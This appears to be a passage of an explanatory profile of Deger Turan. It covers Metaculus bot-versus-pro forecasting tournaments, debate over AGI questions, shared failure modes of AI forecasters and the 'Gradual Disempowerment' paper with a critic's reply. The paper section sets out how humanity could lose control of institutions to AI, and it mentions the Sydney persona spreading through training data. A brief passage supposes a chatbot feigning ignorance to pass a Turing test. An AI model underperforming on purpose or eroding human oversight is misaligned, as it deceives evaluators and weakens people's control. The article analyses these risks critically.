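The first tournament opened on 8 July 2024 with more than 300 yes-or-no questions, $30,000 in prizes and ten pro forecasters for comparison, according to Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking* (2024). Each question stayed open for 24 hours. Nobody yet knew the answers, so no model could have learned them in training, as often happens when researchers test AI on past events.

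Developers ran the bots on their own computers so that companies wouldn't have to hand over private code. They could improve a bot during the season but couldn't adjust it for a particular question, and no human could take part in a forecast. Every bot had to post its reasoning, but Metaculus didn't score it. OpenAI and Anthropic donated credits for using their models, and some competitors received up to $5,000 worth.

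Metaculus relied on participants' honesty to enforce the ban on human help. Turan thought the number of questions would deter cheating and that the posted reasoning might expose it. His interviewer suggested that a person might not improve a bot's forecasts, though a skilled one probably could have in 2024, since the pros were clearly better than the bots. Cheating would have made the bots look stronger, so it can't explain why they lost. By 2026 a new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes, which would make cheating by hand exhausting.

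### Measles

Some early bots contradicted themselves. In Turan's example, they gave a 75 percent chance of more than 200 measles cases and a 70 percent chance of more than 300. That leaves 5 percent for the range between, yet when asked about that range directly, they said 65 percent. (The interview transcript has "less than 200", apparently a slip, because his subtraction only works with "more than".)

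The contradiction proves that at least one answer was wrong but doesn't show which. Turan suggested first having a language model write an explicit mathematical model, then taking every answer from it, so that the probabilities would have to be consistent. A person could also inspect the mathematical model and find the faulty assumption.

Besides being inconsistent, the bots in the first tournament were worse than the pros at telling apart questions that turned out Yes and those that turned out No, which better arithmetic alone would not have fixed. The pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on the Yes questions than on the No questions, while the bots' was only 21 points higher (Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*).

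### Bots against pros

For each comparison, Metaculus combines its pros' forecasts into one forecast and the leading bots' forecasts into another, then gives the bot team a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and the probability the pros gave it. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the pros did better.

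| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If the pros gave 70 percent to an event that then happened, the bots would score −20 for giving it 57 percent and −1.25 for giving it 69 percent.

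The bots seemed to get worse over the first four tournaments, although the models behind them were improving. The intervals are wide enough that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. The contests also changed. In the fourth quarter of 2024 the bot "team" was a single bot, according to an earlier Metaculus report, and in early 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions. There is no comparison with pros for the autumn 2025 tournament.

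The spring 2026 result is based on 99 questions. The pros did better on 64 percent of them, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the overall difference was too small to rule out luck. Individually, nine of the ten pros still finished above every bot. The pros could read and discuss each other's forecasts, so their errors may have been more alike, which would reduce the benefit of combining their forecasts.

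In 2024, Turan bet that a simple bot would finish in the top three or five, and he was right for about a year. Metaculus enters its own bots, which search the news and run one short prompt several times. One of them came fourth in the first tournament, and another won in early 2025. By spring 2026, the best of them ranked 18th out of 173, behind bots with more elaborate research methods.

In May 2026, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) extended the trend and estimated that single-prompt bots would pass the pros around June 2027. That date now looks too late, given results published since. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's separate benchmark. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock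 Among the Machines* (2026), on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies, but the leaderboard is public. In November, Alexander wrote that specialised AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, and that general models were about six months behind.

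So the pros have probably lost the narrow lead they held in the spring. Turan said in 2024 that bots beating the crowd would not by itself make the world better. He was more excited that a bot could write a whole paper, for a few cents, explaining its forecast.

### When will AGI arrive?

Metaculus is probably best known for two 2020 questions about when AI will meet a weaker and a stronger definition of AGI. The weaker one includes a Turing test with expert interrogators. Turan's interviewer complained that this test no longer measured anything important. Interrogators can recognize a chatbot by its unusually broad knowledge, so a developer could help it pass by making it say "I don't know" more often, which would also make it less useful.

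Turan agreed that he didn't love the wording, but he thought the questions had been useful in 2020 and had probably made more people take AI's impact seriously. Nobody can know which wording will still be informative years later. If he were starting again, he would write about 30 questions on different aspects of AGI and track them together as an index. He was more interested in a series called "Five Years After AGI", because the answers show what people think "AGI" means.

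He considers imitation a low bar. He said people at AOI used to joke that if Jerusalem isn't a united and peaceful city after AGI, "maybe your AGI isn't ambitious enough".

The Turing test problem would have affected an index less, since one outdated item would have moved it only slightly. But a single question with a date eventually gets an answer, and everyone who forecast on it gets a score. The parts of an index can resolve in the same way, but the choice of parts and weights is never tested like this.

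### Could AI forecasters all fail together?

The interview took place shortly after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. The interviewer asked whether a society that relied on a few AI forecasters might suffer a similar failure, with all of them wrong at once. Turan answered that "decentralization is key". He said open-source code would let many groups run their own sites with different methods, and that he would count it as a success if someone else's AI ensemble became more reliable than Metaculus.

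This protects against an outage or one organisation having too much control, but less against shared mistakes, because separate groups can build on the same model. In the spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey had all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine had used GPT-5.4. If that model misjudges, say, Turkish elections, all ten bots may make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

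Some developers are aware of this danger. The maker of the best open-source bot in the tournament added xAI's Grok because its errors overlapped less with those of the other models. Metaculus could show how serious the danger is by publishing how often the leading bots miss badly on the same questions, and how often the pros miss them too.

Turan had a slightly different fear, that bots would produce reasoning that seems sound but is too hard for people to check. Everyone would then have to defer to it, as most people already do with legal documents. He called that the failure of epistemic security. A second AI could help check the first one's reasoning, but it would help less if both run on the same model.

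## The gradual disempowerment paper and his other roles

Turan's fear that everyone will have to defer to AI reasoning is part of a larger worry in a paper he co-wrote. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its own affairs without any AI trying to seize power. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand work to AI because it was better or cheaper, leaving people with little say over the economy, culture or the state.

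The paper came out in January 2025, with Turan listed fourth of six authors. Jan Kulveit, of the ACS research group at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas, of Telic Research, contributed equally and are listed first. Nora Ammann works with Kulveit's group and at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. David Krueger, of the Mila institute and the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud, of the University of Toronto, are machine learning researchers.

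### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though not always, and not necessarily fairly. People keep them this way partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the paper puts more weight on the less visible fact that institutions can't run without people. Companies need staff and customers with wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers who will follow orders. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

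US consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Most production is therefore for ordinary people, who can pay for it because someone needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person had to know which sum to do. AI may learn to do both, and then a firm that insists on human review of every decision will lose business to one that doesn't. Expecting AI to replace human work can speed up the change, because people and companies stop paying for training in skills they think AI will soon have.

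Harmful ideas in culture have so far been limited because a belief that ruined the community holding it also lost its believers. Ideas that AI systems write, pass on and read would not have this limit. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Unrelated models can now adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. This is decent evidence that a pattern can persist through training data, but it was mostly people who spread Sydney, because they found it entertaining.

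The loss of influence could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people may be richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce and share more art than ever but remain marginal within modern states. If it is absolute, people struggle to get necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

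### A country that no longer needs its taxpayers

The argument is easiest to follow for the state. Suppose a country spends $1 billion on universities, which raises graduates' wages enough to bring in $1.2 billion in extra tax. Even a selfish government would fund them. If AI does most of the work and graduates' wages hardly matter, the same spending might bring back only $200 million, turning a gain of $200 million into a loss of $800 million. Voters could still insist on keeping the universities, but the government would no longer have a financial reason of its own to fund them.

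Something similar already happens in rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. They depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, but it also taxes its people heavily and needs them to work.

A government today can't treat its people too badly, because it recruits its police and soldiers from among them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop a protest before it grew. AI could also draft and interpret laws that people can't follow without AI's help. Elections might continue, with the winners asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them.

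Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay every citizen an income would protect people from the economy by making them depend on the state, just as the state is losing its reasons to care about them. The government would no longer have to keep citizens productive to collect taxes, and it could threaten to cut their payments. Similarly, a state that protects citizens from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

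This is the paper's best argument, though it may understate the power of the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, and in many democracies they receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they turn out at elections. It is harder to say whether votes would still have this power if the state no longer needed anyone's work, including that of the officials and soldiers who now make sure that a losing government leaves.

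### The proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say plainly that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They propose work of four kinds:

- Measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex legislation has become.
- Limiting AI's influence, by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, or taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation.
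- Strengthening human influence, through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools, such as conditional prediction markets.
- Research on how to keep a whole society of people and AI systems working for human interests, which they call "ecosystem alignment".

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that the limits will mostly be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around rules that cost them more money, and a country that restrains itself may fall behind one that doesn't.

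The paper has about a line each on forecasting and public deliberation, the two main subjects of Turan's career. Both could help people notice disempowerment early and agree on a response, but neither gives them any leverage. With a good forecast, the citizens of the invented country might learn ten years ahead that their universities will lose their funding, which would help if they acted while the government still needed them. According to the paper, direct democracy might not be enough either, because AI could change what voters ask for by shaping their culture.

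### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the paper includes only feedback loops that make matters worse and leaves out the people who would fight back. He expects people who lose jobs or freedoms to AI to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke power looms in 1811 and 1812. Many workers under threat today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He can imagine an "AI-resistance movement" facing a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI.

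Jedlička also doubts that the result would be the same everywhere, though Kulveit and colleagues describe a "global and permanent" disempowerment. The European Union has strict AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's government tightly controls deployment, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures.

The "social singularity" of his title is the point at which expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops, before the technology arrives. A prediction can then defeat itself, because if enough people believe they are about to lose their influence, they may prevent that loss.

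Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have answered Jedlička, but they had anticipated part of his objection. They reply "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice and coordinate. Companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and automated security forces could make protest ineffective. They expect competition to push every state in the same direction, despite differences between countries. That is plausible for armies but less convincing for courts or schools, where it's not obvious what a country loses by being slower.

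Jedlička is right that the paper says little about conflict, and this makes a smooth decline look more likely than it is. He is a little unfair about the feedback loops, since the paper considers regulation and redistribution as checks, even if its authors expect both to fall short. His examples also partly support the paper's argument. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and although Hollywood writers, whose 2023 strike he also cites, won limits on the use of AI, they could do so because the studios needed them, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would not have that leverage.

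So the disagreement is largely about timing. Resistance works best while employers and governments still depend on people, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a government that suppressed the revolt might end up stronger.

### Turan's part in it

There is no public account of who wrote which part of the paper. The lines on forecasting and democratic processes match Turan's work, but several of his co-authors could have written them.

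Turan had already expressed this general view in December 2023. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) described governments, firms and NGOs as the most powerful systems of the day, and wanted the most powerful systems to act on "the will of humanity". Andrew Konya, the lead author, worked at Remesh, the online dialogue company. He and his coauthors were optimistic about deliberative technology, tools that help large groups discuss and decide together, and said that institutions were already using it to bring governance and diplomacy closer to what people want. The 2025 paper treats institutions in the same way but is much less optimistic about such tools.

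Turan told Audrey Tang that safe AI would be trivial once society was aligned. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues something close to the reverse, that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not keep society aligned. A person can hold both views, but the second is much easier to defend. For example, a company's AI could follow every instruction while the company used it to replace its staff and lobby against regulation.

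### Jobs and unions

Turan's most relevant public statements since then are about work. In April 2026 he recorded *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026), an episode of Scaling Laws, a podcast from the legal and security site Lawfare, with host Kevin Frazier. They discussed forecasts from Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which differed strikingly from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. The forecasts pointed to a possible fall in total employment by 2035 and to more pressure on people starting their careers. According to Lawfare, the two also discussed what would happen to local economies if high-paying sectors shrank, and to students if four-year degrees became less common. Turan described forecasting as "epistemic infrastructure" that a government needs to form accurate beliefs and update them quickly.

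These forecasts bear on the first step of the disempowerment argument, that AI will make institutions need people less, but they don't settle it. Employment can also fall because a population ages, and people can keep their jobs while losing bargaining power. Labour's share of national income would be a closer measure. Jedlička's point about predictions applies here too, since a forecast of falling employment may turn out wrong if it frightens a government into protecting jobs.

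Turan also mentors fellows at MATS, a research training programme. His listed topics include gradual disempowerment, forecasting, using language models to model real-world situations, designing tests of AI capabilities, mechanisms for coordination, and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. MATS has offered his stream in the San Francisco Bay Area, with one to two hours of individual mentoring a week, and also lists one in London. He prefers applied work and writes that he is "not personally interested in pursuing paper publications", though he will support fellows who are. It is unclear what his fellows have produced so far.

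He names labour unions as one area with many opportunities. This continues his work with the veterans' health union. Unions are a sensible place to apply the paper's argument because their power comes from employers needing their members. A tool that helps members agree on a demand within days is most useful while employers still need them.

### Advice to the intelligence agencies

Turan's main connection with the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, is a memo it published in Day One 2025, a series of policy proposals. The memo, *Collaborative Intelligence* (Turan, Hickman and Barrett, 2024), urged the incoming US administration to resume work on crowd forecasting in the intelligence agencies.

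US intelligence had already paid for large forecasting tournaments. In the memo, Turan and his co-authors criticised the organisers for choosing questions that were easy to write and settle over ones that policymakers cared about. Later attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis failed, largely because of internal politics. Turan and his co-authors therefore wanted officials to help write the questions, forecasts to appear beside the usual analysis in regular briefings, and someone to check afterwards whether a forecast had influenced a decision. They also thought forecasting could reveal concerns that staff hesitate to raise in front of their superiors.

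The memo opens with a quotation from Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND. He says that since the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions of dollars, improving forecasts by one percentage point would be worth tens of billions. His conclusion seems hasty, because a better forecast saves nothing unless it changes the decision, which is the problem the memo describes.

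Metaculus could gain from more government interest in forecasting, and the memo shows a Metaculus dashboard as an example. But it proposes that RAND or MITRE, another research organisation, run the programme. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, had worked on forecasting projects at MITRE, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Molly Hickman*. It is unclear whether the intelligence agencies acted on the memo.

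The Federation of American Scientists has a profile of Turan, apparently because of the memo, and nothing suggests that he holds a post there. Before his appointment at Metaculus, the federation interviewed his predecessor about a climate forecasting tournament (*Prepping for the CLIMATE TIPPING POINTS TOURNAMENT with Metaculus’ Gaia Dempsey*).

Turan also seems to have been a guest at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. The institute lists two recordings with him: a set of short talks from its Existential Hope Day in 2023 and a talk called "Digital Ghosts".

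### His position at AOI

Turan's biographies conflict on whether he still has a formal role at AOI. *Gradual Disempowerment* lists him at both AOI and Metaculus, so he kept some tie to the institute until at least January 2025, nine months after Metaculus announced his appointment. MATS also invites his fellows to use resources from "Metaculus and/or AI Objectives Institute".

The most likely explanation is that he stopped running AOI when he moved to Metaculus but kept the title, or at least an affiliation, for some time afterwards. If so, the MATS listing where he is still president could be out of date, or the post could no longer involve daily work.
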